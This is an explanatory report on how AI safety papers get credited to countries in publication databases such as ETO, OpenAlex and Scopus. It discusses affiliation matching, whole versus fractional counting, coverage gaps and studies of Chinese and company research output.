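# Measuring which countries produce AI safety research with unreliable publication data

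## How a research paper comes to be counted for a country

Statements about which countries do AI safety research are usually based on counts of published papers. AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm or pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Adversarial robustness research is the study of how well a model withstands inputs designed to make it fail, such as a photograph with a few pixels altered so that a classifier mislabels it.

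The most quoted figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On ETO's *AI safety* page, the United States leads with 11,829 English-language papers from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total. China has 6,772 (12%), Germany 2,588 (5%), the United Kingdom 2,471 (4%) and India 2,327 (4%). Results differ by subject. On ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* page, nine of the ten institutions with the most papers are Chinese, and the other is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

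Each country's count comes from a series of steps, most of them run by software. An author lists an affiliation, the organisation where they did the work, and the publisher passes that text on to a database. A program matches the text to an entry in a list of known organisations, and the entry gives the country. A counting rule then determines how much the paper adds to that country's total. If a step fails, the paper usually stays in the world total, because its title and abstract are enough to identify it as AI safety research, but it isn't counted for any country.

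### From the printed page to a country

An imaginary paper has six authors, four at American institutions, one at a Chinese institution and one at a French one. One of the authors at an American institution gives their affiliation as "Department of Cognitive Sciences, School of Social Sciences, University of California, Irvine, California;". That line is real and appears in ROR's *Announcing a new affiliation matching strategy* (2025) as an example of an affiliation that software can fail to place.

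An affiliation shows only where an author works. ETO's tables include a note that some articles lack information about "author nationality", but this wording is loose, since a French citizen working at Irvine counts for the United States. The affiliation also stays with the paper when the author moves. ETO's *Documentation* gives the example of a professor who leaves Georgetown for Oxford, whose earlier papers still count for Georgetown and the United States while later ones count for Britain.

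Software can place the affiliation line only after it reaches a database. Journal publishers typically register each new paper with Crossref, an agency that issues permanent identifiers (DOIs), but the records they deposit don't always include affiliations. OpenAlex, a free and open database of scholarly works, takes much of its data from such records. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million journal articles and found that many recent records had authors' names but no affiliations. This is probably partly because Elsevier and Springer Nature, two of the largest publishers, do not share affiliations through Crossref, though Wiley does. If the six-author paper had appeared in an Elsevier journal in 2025, OpenAlex might well have listed all six names without any affiliations. OpenAlex can also get the missing text from other sources,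 and its *How it's built* lists direct feeds from publishers, journal web pages and more than 50 million open-access PDFs.

Authors post preprints online without waiting for a journal, and their affiliations often exist only as text on the first page of a PDF. COMET (2026), a community project on open research metadata, tried to recover these affiliations for the whole of arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. The project converted about 2.8 million papers to plain text, used a language model to extract each author's affiliations, and sent the results to a matching service. The service identified an organisation for 75.8% of the 12.1 million extracted pairs of author and affiliation.

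OpenAlex keeps the affiliation line as it arrived, typing errors included. OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings* defines a raw affiliation string as this text before any software has interpreted it. Affiliation matching means working out which organisation the string names, which is difficult because people write the same name in so many ways. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* reports almost 200,000 distinct strings for the University of British Columbia alone, including "UBC" and "University of Brtish Columbia". Across all institutions, OpenAlex has linked more than 150 million strings to over 130,000 organisations.

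The match uses the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list that gives each research organisation a permanent identifier. This is useful because organisations rename themselves, merge, split and shut down. Each entry also includes the organisation's names, its location and links to its parent and child organisations. The April 2026 release contains 125,065 organisations (ROR, 2026).

In December 2025, ROR's default matching method found no match for the affiliation line on the imaginary paper, even though the University of California, Irvine has an entry. A newer method, then in preview, linked the line to the right entry. A database using the older method would have lost one American author, even though neither the paper nor the university had changed.

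OpenAlex uses its own matcher, which it replaced with version 3.0 on 28 September 2026. For each string, the new version finds about 18 candidate institutions, scores each with a small model, then selects none, one or several, using ROR's data on which organisations belong to which. OpenAlex reports that this version identifies exactly the right institutions for 89% of a random sample of strings, up from 73% for the previous version. Further releases will keep changing the institution counts, mostly upward. A rise in a country's total for 2021, for example, may therefore be due only to improvements made to the software in 2026.

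When an affiliation is matched to a ROR entry, the country comes from the ROR record. Without a match, OpenAlex may still get the country from the affiliation string if the address names it. A string that ends in "USA" can therefore count for the United States even when the organisation is unknown, which is useful for comparing countries rather than universities. The database cannot assign a country when a group is too new or too small to have a ROR entry and its paper gives the group's name without an address, even though a reader could quickly find out where the group works.

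Matching can also be wrong, as when OpenAlex linked a Japanese engineering company to a Chinese organisation with a nearly identical name. OpenAlex also notes that if part of an organisation has no entry of its own, an affiliation naming that part can match only the parent. A paper from a multinational's foreign branch may therefore be counted for the country where the company has its headquarters.

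### The databases

OpenAlex collects records of journal articles, conference papers, preprints and the contents of thousands of university repositories. It started from the last open release of Microsoft Academic Graph, a discontinued Microsoft database that it adopted in 2021, and now covers more than 500 million works. Anyone can download the whole catalogue for free, so a reader who doubts a match can look up the raw string behind it.

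The two main commercial indexes are Elsevier's Scopus and Clarivate's Web of Science, which both sell access by subscription. They cover only the journals and conference proceedings they select, so a paper published elsewhere never enters their main collections, even if it clearly lists its authors' affiliations.

ETO's country figures rest on none of these three alone. They rest on the Merged Academic Corpus, a combined database of over 280 million articles that ETO assembles from five sources:

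- The Lens, a commercial platform that also tracks which patents cite which papers
- arXiv
- Papers with Code, a free collection of machine learning papers
- Semantic Scholar, a large open database that also supplies full texts
- OpenAlex

Because the sources overlap, ETO first has to find duplicates. Two records count as the same paper if they agree on at least two of four items: title, abstract, reference list and DOI. Agreement on one of the four is enough if the year or the authors' last names also match, and a further test catches papers from the same year with almost identical titles and abstracts. Merging helps country counts because a preprint record with no affiliations can get them from the published version's record. It works least well on records with little metadata, which would benefit most from it. If two versions of a paper aren't merged, they count as two papers in the corpus,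 and one of them may have no country.

ETO then ignores the cleaned-up affiliations that its sources provide and runs the raw strings through its own matching software, partly to recognise that "Google", "Google Cloud Services", "Google UK" and "AI Team - Google Research" may all refer to the same company. If the result has a ROR identifier, ETO takes the country from ROR; otherwise, it uses the country its own model inferred. If neither yields a country, the field stays blank. ETO reports that 28% of the distinct organisations in the corpus have no country. This figure is a poor guide to the share of papers affected, because it counts a large university and a company with one publication equally. A separate gap arises earlier, because none of the five sources supplied any author data for 21% of the articles.

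ETO uses "country" to mean any entity with its own code in the international standard ISO 3166-1. Hong Kong has such a code, so its papers may appear under Hong Kong instead of China. A reader who wants a total for China including Hong Kong has to check whether the table's figure for China already includes it.

The make-up of the corpus biases the comparison with China before any matching begins. Like many organisations outside China, ETO has lost the better access it once had to journals published there. Partly for that reason, the Research Almanac, the website on which ETO publishes its tables, counts only papers with an English title or abstract. The tables therefore compare each country's output of AI safety papers that are visible in English, and ETO warns readers to take particular care with its figures on China. A paper in a Chinese-language journal can count only if one of ETO's sources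 includes it and it has an English title or abstract. Many papers in journals published in China are missing from those sources.

Outsiders cannot download the Merged Academic Corpus because some of its data come under commercial licences. They can use it only through ETO's tools and other publishers' charts. Our World in Data, for instance, takes its figures on AI publications from CSET, which derives them from the same corpus, so its agreement with ETO on which country leads is not independent evidence. OpenAlex is one of the corpus's five sources, so some of its gaps will carry over, although the other four sources can fill part of them.

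### Whole and fractional counting

Suppose every step has worked and all six authors on the imaginary paper have a country. The paper can then be counted in two common ways. Whole counting gives one paper to every country that appears on it, so the United States, China and France each get one. Fractional counting divides one paper equally among the authors, so the United States gets four sixths, and China and France get one sixth each. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses this same mix of authors to explain fractional counting in its methodological note *OpenAlex*, and it publishes both kinds of count. ETO uses whole counting, crediting a country with any paper that has at least one author at an organisation there.

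The choice makes a large difference for a country whose researchers mostly join international teams, but little difference for one whose researchers mostly write with each other. For example, a field might have ten papers: the six-author paper, five with only American authors, three with only Chinese authors, and one whose affiliation data is missing.

| | Whole count | Share of ten papers | Fractional count | Share of ten papers |
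|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 60% | 5 4/6 | 56.7% |
| China | 4 | 40% | 3 1/6 | 31.7% |
| France | 1 | 10% | 1/6 | 1.7% |
| No country | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |

The American share barely changes, while the French share is six times as large under whole counting. The three countries' whole-count shares add up to 110%, even though one paper in the field has no country, because the six-author paper is counted three times, once for each country. Subtracting whole-count shares from 100% therefore does not give the rest of the world's share.

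The counting method can also change the order of countries. If three papers each have six authors, one from France and none from Germany, and two other papers have only German authors, France leads by 3 to 2 under whole counting. Under fractional counting, Germany leads by 2 to 0.5.

Both rules are valid, but they measure different things. A whole count gives the number of papers in which a country's institutions took part. A fractional count estimates how much of the output came from those institutions, assuming that all authors contributed equally, which is often untrue of a paper with a lead author and several advisers. The fractional count better fits a claim such as "country X produces a fifth of the research".

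Missing data also affects the two rules differently. If the software misses one of the four Americans on the six-author paper, the United States still gets its full point under whole counting because of the other three. If it misses the only French author, France gets nothing. Whole counting is therefore less likely to miss a country that supplies several authors to a paper than a country that supplies one. Fractional counting needs a country for every author, so when one is missing, someone has to decide whether to leave a sixth of the paper unassigned or divide the whole paper among the other five authors. A published share can depend on that decision even if the table doesn't mention it.

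A country's share also depends on whether the total includes papers that have not been assigned to any country. In the ten-paper field, the United States has 60% of all papers by whole counting, but 67% of the nine papers that have a country. The gap can be much wider with real data, since the OECD found affiliation information for only about 51% of AI publications in OpenAlex.

ETO's tables appear to divide by all papers in the field, with or without a country. The 11,829 American papers and the 21% share imply a world total of about 56,000. The shares of the ten leading countries add up to 57%, but that sum can count joint papers more than once, so those countries appear on at most 57% of the papers. The rest come from other countries or have no country, and the table doesn't show how many are in each group. If the matches are right, the United States took part in at least 21% of the papers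 ETO has found, and more if some of the papers without a country are American.

### Four views of what the counts are worth

Some people think open databases are good enough for comparing countries. A country is easier to establish than an institution, because a database can fall back on the printed address, and errors in single papers may matter little in totals of many thousands. Others prefer the commercial indexes, Scopus and Web of Science, and accept losing preprints and minor venues because a smaller, more selective collection ought to have more complete affiliations.

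Others would build a separate collection for AI safety by first gathering the field's papers, then taking the affiliations directly from them. This takes more work but avoids relying on what publishers choose to deposit. The most sceptical view is that paper counts cannot show a country's research capacity, however good the data become, because capacity includes trained people, money and computing power, and some research never becomes a paper. ETO cautions that military and commercial research may never appear in open sources, and that it cannot tell how much of this research exists.

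## The case for open databases and the case for commercial ones

OpenAlex has far more papers than Scopus or Web of Science, but the two commercial databases usually have better records of where authors worked, which are needed to count papers by country. AI safety researchers publish largely on arXiv and at machine learning conferences, so missing papers matter as much in this field as missing affiliations.

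### More papers, open to inspection

Culbert, Hobert and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus*, counted 243 million records in OpenAlex in 2023, against 71 million in Web of Science and 66 million in Scopus. They matched 16.8 million papers from 2015 to 2022 across all three databases, which was 74% of the Web of Science records for that period but only 22% of the OpenAlex records.

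OpenAlex includes preprints, minor conferences and journals from countries that the commercial indexes cover thinly. Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, cite earlier work that found 75% of OpenAlex is in English, compared with 95% of Web of Science. For AI safety, the preprints probably matter most, because some papers appear only on arXiv.

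Openness also makes mistakes easier to find, since anyone can read the raw affiliation strings and the code that matches them to organisations. OpenAlex reports that, for most academic institutions, fewer than 2% of the links it makes are wrong (precision above 98%) and it misses fewer than 10% of the links it should make (recall above 90%). Those figures are for universities, but much AI safety research comes from companies and small nonprofits.

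Fewer people can correct a mistake in OpenAlex than can find one. OpenAlex first offered its tool for editing affiliation matches to paying members. According to its plans for 2026, memberships that include this right cost $5,000 or $20,000 a year. A member's corrections reach all users within a day, so everyone gets better data, but a university that pays will probably end up with a more complete record than one that doesn't.

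Supporters of open data also argue that many errors don't matter when papers are counted by country. If software credits a paper to the wrong university in Munich, Germany's total is still right. Missing affiliations lower a country's count, but they don't change the ranking if every country loses the same share. Unequal losses, however, can create a false lead. If the United States and China each have 1,000 papers, and the database loses 20% of the American papers and 40% of the Chinese ones, it shows the United States ahead by 800 to 600.

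Several widely quoted organisations have accepted OpenAlex as good enough. The OECD uses it for its AI publication data, and ETO as one of its five sources. Leiden University's Centre for Science and Technology Studies uses it for an open edition of its university ranking. The AI Index, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has used it since 2025.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024. China accounts for 17.8%, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. The largest category, at 39.3%, is "unknown", and Stanford HAI says this spike probably reflects changes in the metadata. The American share fell by three percentage points in the same year, but some of that fall may be due to American papers moving into the unknown category.

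The AI Index also assigns some papers to countries that the papers themselves don't state. When a paper lists no affiliation, OpenAlex may infer one from the author's most recent publications. This gives a country to some papers that would otherwise have none, but the country is wrong if the author moved abroad between those publications and the paper.

### How far the database changes a country's share

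The same database can produce very different national shares. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used the OECD's figures, which come from OpenAlex, and found that China produced nearly 36% of AI publications in 2025. That is twice the share in the AI Index.

Most of the gap seems to come from papers with no country assigned. Hung's national shares add up to 100%, so they apparently leave those papers out, and the OECD found affiliations for only about half of its AI publications. The AI Index includes them in an "unknown" category. Without that category, China's share rises from 17.8% to 29% and the American share from 7.3% to 12%. The remaining difference could come from the year, how each organisation identifies AI papers, or the counting method, as the OECD uses fractional counting and the AI Index uses whole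 counting.

A comparison across databases is more reassuring. Hung cites a 2024 study by Carchiolo and Malgeri, who searched Scopus with 18 keywords and used raw counts. They also found that China overtook the United States in AI publications. The change of leader is probably real, since it appears in two databases with different definitions of AI and different counting rules. This agreement is much weaker evidence about the size of China's lead, and it provides little evidence about the order of countries that are close together. In ETO's AI safety table, for example, Germany is 5% ahead of the United Kingdom, and almost any change of method could reverse them.

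Mongeon and colleagues instead compared individual records, matching 6.6 million papers from 2021 to 2023 that appear in both OpenAlex and Web of Science. Among the articles and reviews, the two databases differed on the number of authors in 1.2% of cases and on the publication year in 8.1%. Fractional counting divides the credit for a paper by its number of authors, but differences in that number are rare. Differences in publication year are common enough to affect a chart of annual output, since the same paper can count for 2023 in one database and 2024 in the other.

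### Better records of where authors work

The commercial indexes have many affiliations that OpenAlex lacks. Elsevier owns Scopus, so Scopus has the affiliations that Elsevier's journals don't pass on through Crossref. Jahn (2025) told other OpenAlex users in *Decrease in affiliation metadata* that in December 2025 only about 6% of Elsevier's articles from that year had affiliation data in OpenAlex's new system. A researcher comparing countries at that time had a strong reason to pay for Scopus.

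Scopus also lets organisations maintain their own profiles by adding departments, laboratories and hospitals. For example, the main Scopus profile of Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich has 202,000 documents, or 239,000 with its subsidiary profiles included, according to *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (Lovakov and Sterligov, 2026). The Times Higher Education and QS university rankings rely on Scopus, and Türkiye's Council of Higher Education chose it to monitor the country's universities from 2026.

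Only some organisations do this curation. Of the 200 German institutions that Lovakov and Sterligov studied, 92 have no subsidiary profiles, while 14 have ten or more. Some of the 92 may be too small to need any, but a large university that neglects its profile can look less productive than a rival that maintains one.

Commercial indexes have also had incomplete affiliations at times. Mongeon and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found more than 20% of author addresses missing from Web of Science, with large differences between years and types of document. A later study found incomplete links between authors and affiliations in 8% of papers from 2008 to 2012, but that share fell below 1.5% after Web of Science updated its data. Commercial licences also prevent researchers from publishing the underlying records, so a reader who doubts a national total usually can't check it.

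### What happened with 200 German institutions

Lovakov and Sterligov's study is the most detailed recent comparison of the two kinds of database. They began with 2,074 journals in the top tier of Norway's official register. OpenAlex usually had more items per journal, but many of the extra items weren't research papers. For *Cancer Research*, OpenAlex had about 40,000 items from 2020 to 2024 and Scopus had about 2,000, partly because OpenAlex includes conference abstracts and posters.

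To isolate the effect of affiliations, the study then kept only journals with nearly the same total in both databases. The revised version, which uses data from October 2026, covers 630 such journals and the 200 German institutions with the most publications in Scopus. It counts links between papers and institutions, so a paper from two German universities counts as two links.

OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links than Scopus and a lower count for about two thirds of the institutions. The order of the institutions was almost the same in both databases, with a rank correlation between 0.98 and 0.99 in each year from 2020 to 2025 (1 means an identical order).

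The two databases agree less on individual institutions than that correlation suggests. In 2025, 31% of the institutions had an OpenAlex count more than 10% below their Scopus count, and 14% had one more than 10% above it. The correlation stays high because the institutions range from small institutes to very large universities. A 15% error rarely changes the order of two institutions that differ greatly in size, but it could easily reorder a group of similar-sized universities.

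OpenAlex did worse in the first version of the study, which used data from November 2025. Nearly all the institutions had fewer papers in OpenAlex, and the gap was widest for 2024. After OpenAlex replaced its matching software in August and September 2026, recent years looked much like earlier ones. Lovakov and Sterligov advise researchers to redo any work on affiliations that used older copies of OpenAlex with the new data.

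They also examined 67 institution-journal pairs where the two databases disagreed strongly. Their figures imply about 4,650 links that only Scopus had and 1,650 that only OpenAlex had. The table shows the causes they found, with some percentages calculated from their counts.

| Cause | Links only in Scopus | Links only in OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|
| The author's entry in OpenAlex lacks the affiliation that Scopus gives | 34.0% | – |
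| The other database has no affiliation text for any author | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| The address names a department, shared centre or related body, so the link is debatable | 16.5% | 0.2% |
| The databases draw the institution's boundaries differently | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| The year or journal differs, or the search left the paper out | 6.4% | 35.1% |
| Unresolved | 9.1% | 37.1% |
| Other | 0.7% | 3.9% |

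Missing affiliation text in OpenAlex accounts for many of the links that only Scopus had. In 1,069 cases OpenAlex had no affiliation text for any of the paper's authors, and in another 599 it had text for other authors but not the one in question. Better matching software can't fix these cases because the text it would need to match is missing.

The disagreements about boundaries are really differences in definition, not errors. Scopus treats University Hospital Leipzig as part of Leipzig University, while OpenAlex follows ROR, which lists the two as related organisations. In the first version of the study, OpenAlex had 91 fewer *Nature Communications* papers for Leipzig than Scopus. The hospital and a biodiversity research centre with a similar status accounted for 50 of the 91. Germany's total is the same under either definition.

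Lovakov and Sterligov checked some of the disagreements against the published articles and found mistakes in both databases. For six selected papers, they confirmed that OpenAlex had left out an author's affiliation or recorded a wrong one. A 2020 physics paper lists A. Lelek only at the University of Antwerp. OpenAlex lists an institute in Minsk instead, while Scopus lists Antwerp but wrongly adds the German research centre DESY. OpenAlex therefore moves this author from Belgium to Belarus, and Scopus gives Germany a share of the credit. For A. Saggio, an author of another paper, OpenAlex matches the article and Scopus again wrongly adds DESY. A study that treats Scopus as correct will therefore count some of Scopus's mistakes as OpenAlex's.

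The 67 combinations can't be used to estimate either database's error rate, because Lovakov and Sterligov chose them for their large disagreements. The main result is also likely to make OpenAlex look better than it is overall, since it comes from leading journals with good coverage in a rich country. Lovakov and Sterligov suspect that the average journal and institution would do worse, and they warn readers not to conclude that "OpenAlex is now just like Scopus".

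The gap for computer science was only 2.4%, across 37 journals. This is encouraging for AI safety, but the study didn't cover the conferences where most machine learning researchers want to publish.

### AI safety as the commercial indexes show it

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus for papers with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. Their collection has 608 documents published between 1995 and June 2025. The United States leads by a wide margin:

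| Country | Documents | Share of 608 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 227 | 37.3% |
| United Kingdom | 115 | 18.9% |
| Germany | 55 | 9.0% |
| China | 49 | 8.1% |
| Australia | 30 | 4.9% |
| Canada | 28 | 4.6% |
| India | 27 | 4.4% |

Azmi and colleagues add the top three countries' shares and conclude that these countries produced over 65% of the research. With whole counts, this total is too high because joint papers count more than once.

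The American lead over China is more than four to one in the Scopus results but less than two to one in ETO's table. This probably has more to do with what each counts as AI safety than with the choice of Scopus. ETO counts a much wider range of work, so it has nearly a hundred times as many papers. A paper on defending image classifiers against altered inputs may never use the phrase "AI safety", and the Scopus search would then miss it even if Scopus had a perfect record of it.

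The ranking of institutions is more fragile. The University of Louisville and the University of Oxford share first place with 25 documents each, but Louisville's position seems to be due to one computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, who also has 25. The same table lists Louisville's engineering school, the J.B. Speed School, separately with 16 documents, even though Azmi and colleagues had standardised institution names before counting and Scopus has curated profiles.

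The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, uses Web of Science for its Critical Technology Tracker. For each technology, the tracker takes the 10% of papers with the most citations over five years and compares how many each country produced, rather than comparing total volume. It covers adversarial AI, which overlaps with adversarial robustness but also includes attacks.

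ASPI's *AUKUS relevant technologies top 10 country snapshot* (2023) covers papers from 2018 to 2022. It found that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the AUKUS security partnership, together led the world in adversarial AI. The snapshot presents this lead as a result of combining their papers, which suggests that China was ahead of each country alone.

The latest update covers 2021 to 2025. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, a March 2026 article in ASPI's own magazine, The Strategist, reports that China leads in 69 of 74 technologies, up from 66. The article gives no separate figure for adversarial AI, but Australia seems to have stayed in the top five. Capital Brief, an Australian news site, listed adversarial AI among the seven technologies in which Australia ranked in the top five in the previous update. The only one of those seven rankings that The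 Strategist reports Australia losing is hydrogen and ammonia for power.

ASPI's results for AI more broadly show how much a country's standing depends on the cut-off for a highly cited paper. In machine learning, the tracker gives China its highest rating for monopoly risk. A country gets this rating when it has more than three times as many highly cited papers as its nearest competitor and at least eight of the top ten institutions. Stanford HAI, using OpenAlex, looked only at the 100 most cited AI publications of 2024 and found 46 with American authors and 41 with Chinese authors. The two results cover different years and subjects and use different databases, but they can both be right. China could dominate the most cited tenth of a very large literature while the United States stays slightly ahead in the top 100 papers.

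### Where AI safety papers go missing

Preprints are the clearest gap in the commercial indexes. Their main collections leave out papers that appear only on arXiv, however often other researchers cite them. OpenAlex includes these papers, and if a record has no country, someone can add it later. COMET's open file of affiliations for all of arXiv makes adding countries much easier than it was a year ago.

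The Scopus collection that Azmi and colleagues built has only 17 papers from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and eight from *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, the series that publishes ICML, another large one. Those numbers seem small for a field of this size, but they show that Scopus indexes both sources. The narrow search terms probably explain more of the shortage than the database does.

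Open databases can also miss papers from central venues. The first version of Lovakov and Sterligov's paper lists 326 *Journal of Machine Learning Research* papers from 2020 to 2024 in OpenAlex and 1,293 in Scopus. Some of the missing papers may be in OpenAlex as arXiv preprints, which a search by journal wouldn't find. Still, OpenAlex's records for one of the field's best-known journals don't include everything in Scopus.

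Neither kind of database reliably covers research that AI companies publish on their own websites. Anthropic, for example, publishes much of its research on the inner workings of models this way. These reports often have no DOI or journal, so OpenAlex and Scopus may both omit them unless the authors also post them to arXiv. Azmi and colleagues' list of the 20 most productive institutions includes Google and Google DeepMind, with seven documents each, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Most companies that publish this way are American, so both kinds of database probably understate the American contribution.

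### What would settle the choice

The best way to choose a database for country totals would be to test both against a list of AI safety papers that neither supplied, such as accepted conference papers and a random sample from arXiv. Someone would read the affiliations on the papers themselves, then calculate the share of each country's papers that each database contains and labels correctly. The database whose shares vary least between countries should be the better choice, even if the other is more complete. A database with 60% of every country's papers will rank the countries correctly, while one with 90% of the American papers and 70% of the Chinese papers can put the wrong country first.

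Nobody has published such a test for AI safety. Until someone does, OpenAlex is the better starting point for country totals, mainly because more of its gaps are visible. A table can include a row for papers without a country, and readers can estimate how much those papers might change the result. They can't do this for papers that a commercial index never selected, because those papers don't appear in its data. OpenAlex loses this advantage if whoever makes the table leaves out the papers without a country and doesn't say so.

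Institution rankings need a different test, because the main difficulty is deciding what belongs to an institution. Anyone comparing databases first has to decide whether the University of Louisville includes its engineering school and whether Leipzig University includes its hospital. Even careful rankings change with the database. The Leiden Ranking uses the same procedure for both its editions, but Dalhousie University ranks 15th in Canada in the Web of Science edition and 13th in the OpenAlex edition.

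AI safety publication counts are small enough that a few errors can change the rankings. In Azmi and colleagues' table, Stanford University is tied for sixth place with 11 documents, and losing two would drop it to a tie for eleventh. Scopus probably has better affiliation data for journal papers, but neither it nor OpenAlex is reliable enough here without a manual check. With only a few dozen papers per institution, that check would take days, and it is easier in OpenAlex, where anyone can read the raw affiliation strings.

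## The case for building a separate collection of papers

Some researchers use the general databases only as a starting point, or not at all, and build their own collections of AI safety papers. This is practical because the field is small. If it takes two minutes to open a PDF and note the authors' countries, one person could process the 608 papers that Azmi and colleagues found in Scopus in about 20 hours. ETO's roughly 56,000 papers would take almost 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

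A separate collection can also include papers that no database holds, and a person can often interpret an affiliation that matching software can't. But someone has to decide which papers belong, and that decision can change a country's total as much as missing affiliations do.

### Counting one country closely

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, regularly counts AI safety papers from China. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers papers and preprints released between April 2023 and May 2024 with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". It includes only research on frontier models, meaning mainly large general-purpose models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, plus AI models for scientific research. It leaves out AI security topics such as the theft of model weights, although the Chinese term for AI safety also covers them. Concordia AI chose a narrow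 scope to be confident about what it included, and acknowledges that this excludes many safety papers on smaller models.

Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the last six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven, for a total of about 130 in 13 months. ETO's total for China averages more than 1,100 papers a year, roughly ten times as many.

Some of the increase may come from researchers changing subject rather than doing more research. A team that switches from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots enters the count even if it writes no more papers. A count with a broader definition would show no change for that team.

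Concordia AI identified the main research groups by looking at the last two or three authors on each paper, who in computer science are usually the senior researchers. A group made the list if one of its researchers held such a position on at least three of the papers. Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 on the October 2023 list, even though the number of papers had more than doubled, but Concordia AI had also made the criteria stricter. It removed five groups, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four.

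The list also shows how loosely "Chinese" can apply. It includes Microsoft's research lab in Asia and a team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that did its safety research in the United States. *The State of AI Safety in China* counts the ByteDance team among the 11 groups but leaves it off the chart of their locations.

With only 11 groups to study, Concordia AI could look at the people in them. Eight groups had a senior author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who ranked among the most cited 2% of scientists in their field. Concordia AI takes this as a sign that the groups' future safety work will be good, though it calls the measures incomplete and slow to update. The measures also cover whole careers, so a researcher may have earned an award for work unrelated to safety.

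Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the report on 14 July 2026. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the new edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about one paper in ten.

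China's output has almost certainly grown a great deal since 2024, when it averaged 15 papers a month. The exact rate is less certain because the latest figures cover single months, and researchers tend to post papers in batches around conference deadlines. The number of groups is harder to interpret. If a group still needs three papers to be counted, a general rise in output will increase the count even if no new groups have formed.

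None of these figures can show whether China is ahead of or behind another country. To find out, someone would have to apply the same rules to American or British papers, including the same standard for a "substantial" contribution. Any difference between Concordia AI's 57 papers a month and an American figure from ETO would mostly reflect their different definitions of AI safety.

### Research that no database holds

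The gaps in OpenAlex's coverage of companies are one of the best arguments for a separate collection. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the research of five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities. The researchers began with OpenAlex and found that it contained no papers from Anthropic, so a ranking based on OpenAlex alone would have given zero to one of the best-known companies in AI safety.

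Research that appears only on Anthropic's website explains part of the gap. However, the company's researchers also post papers on arXiv, most of which OpenAlex includes. Some of their work was therefore probably in the database already, but without a link to the company.

Strauss and colleagues filled the gap with lists of publications from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, partly reusing a list that other researchers had made. They included research blog posts as well as papers, but left out product advertisements, posts that only repeated a paper, and system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a new model. After dividing credit for joint papers among the authors, they counted 62 papers on generative AI for Anthropic and 64 for OpenAI, together about 8% of the five companies' output.

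The repair was uneven because they didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and they say their sample probably understates the companies' impact as a result. The same problem would be more serious in a comparison of countries. Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so adding papers from their websites but not from those of Chinese companies would raise only the American total. Anyone who fills gaps by hand has to look equally hard everywhere, which is difficult if they know one country's organisations much better than another's.

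The safety papers came from a larger set of 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Strauss and colleagues first kept only papers whose titles or abstracts contained words such as "risk", "alignment", "testing" and "control", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI model to pick out the papers that were really about safety and reliability. This left 1,178 papers, about a quarter of those that had passed the keyword search.

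Of these papers, 795 had an author at one of the universities and 383 had an author at one of the companies. Dividing the credit reduces the totals to 438 and 255, which lowers the ratio of universities to companies from 2.1 to 1.7, evidently because the university papers had more co-authors from elsewhere.

An author who listed several affiliations counted for only one of them. If one of them was among the 11 organisations in the study, that organisation got all the credit. A professor with posts at both Tsinghua and Stanford would count entirely for Stanford. This does little harm in a study of 11 organisations, but in a country count it would favour the countries where those organisations are based. Ten of the 11 are American, and the other, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

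Strauss and colleagues wanted to know which risks companies study, not to rank countries. They found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of the universities' papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) also had to choose organisations when they compared AI safety with AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with an earlier collection of peer-reviewed papers and added work from 35 prominent labs and individual researchers, including preprints on their websites. This gave them 1,780 safety papers, the latest from July 2025.

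The 35 names came from earlier surveys of the field. That is reasonable for a study of ideas, but a country count based on the same papers would partly reflect whom the surveys' authors had heard of. A good lab in Shanghai that no survey mentioned could be counted only through the older collection.

### Every paper at three conferences

Collecting every paper from a fixed set of venues avoids choosing which organisations to include. From 2019 to the summer of 2026, the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. The number rose from nine in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 at ICLR and ICML in 2026 (8.3%), with that year's NeurIPS still to come.

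This classification gives figures for organisations but not for countries. A search of the full texts for a list of known safety organisations and funders confirmed a connection in about 600 papers, or about a quarter of the total. The rest came from people with no identified link to any organisation or funder on the list, so the organisation figures can't be turned into a country table.

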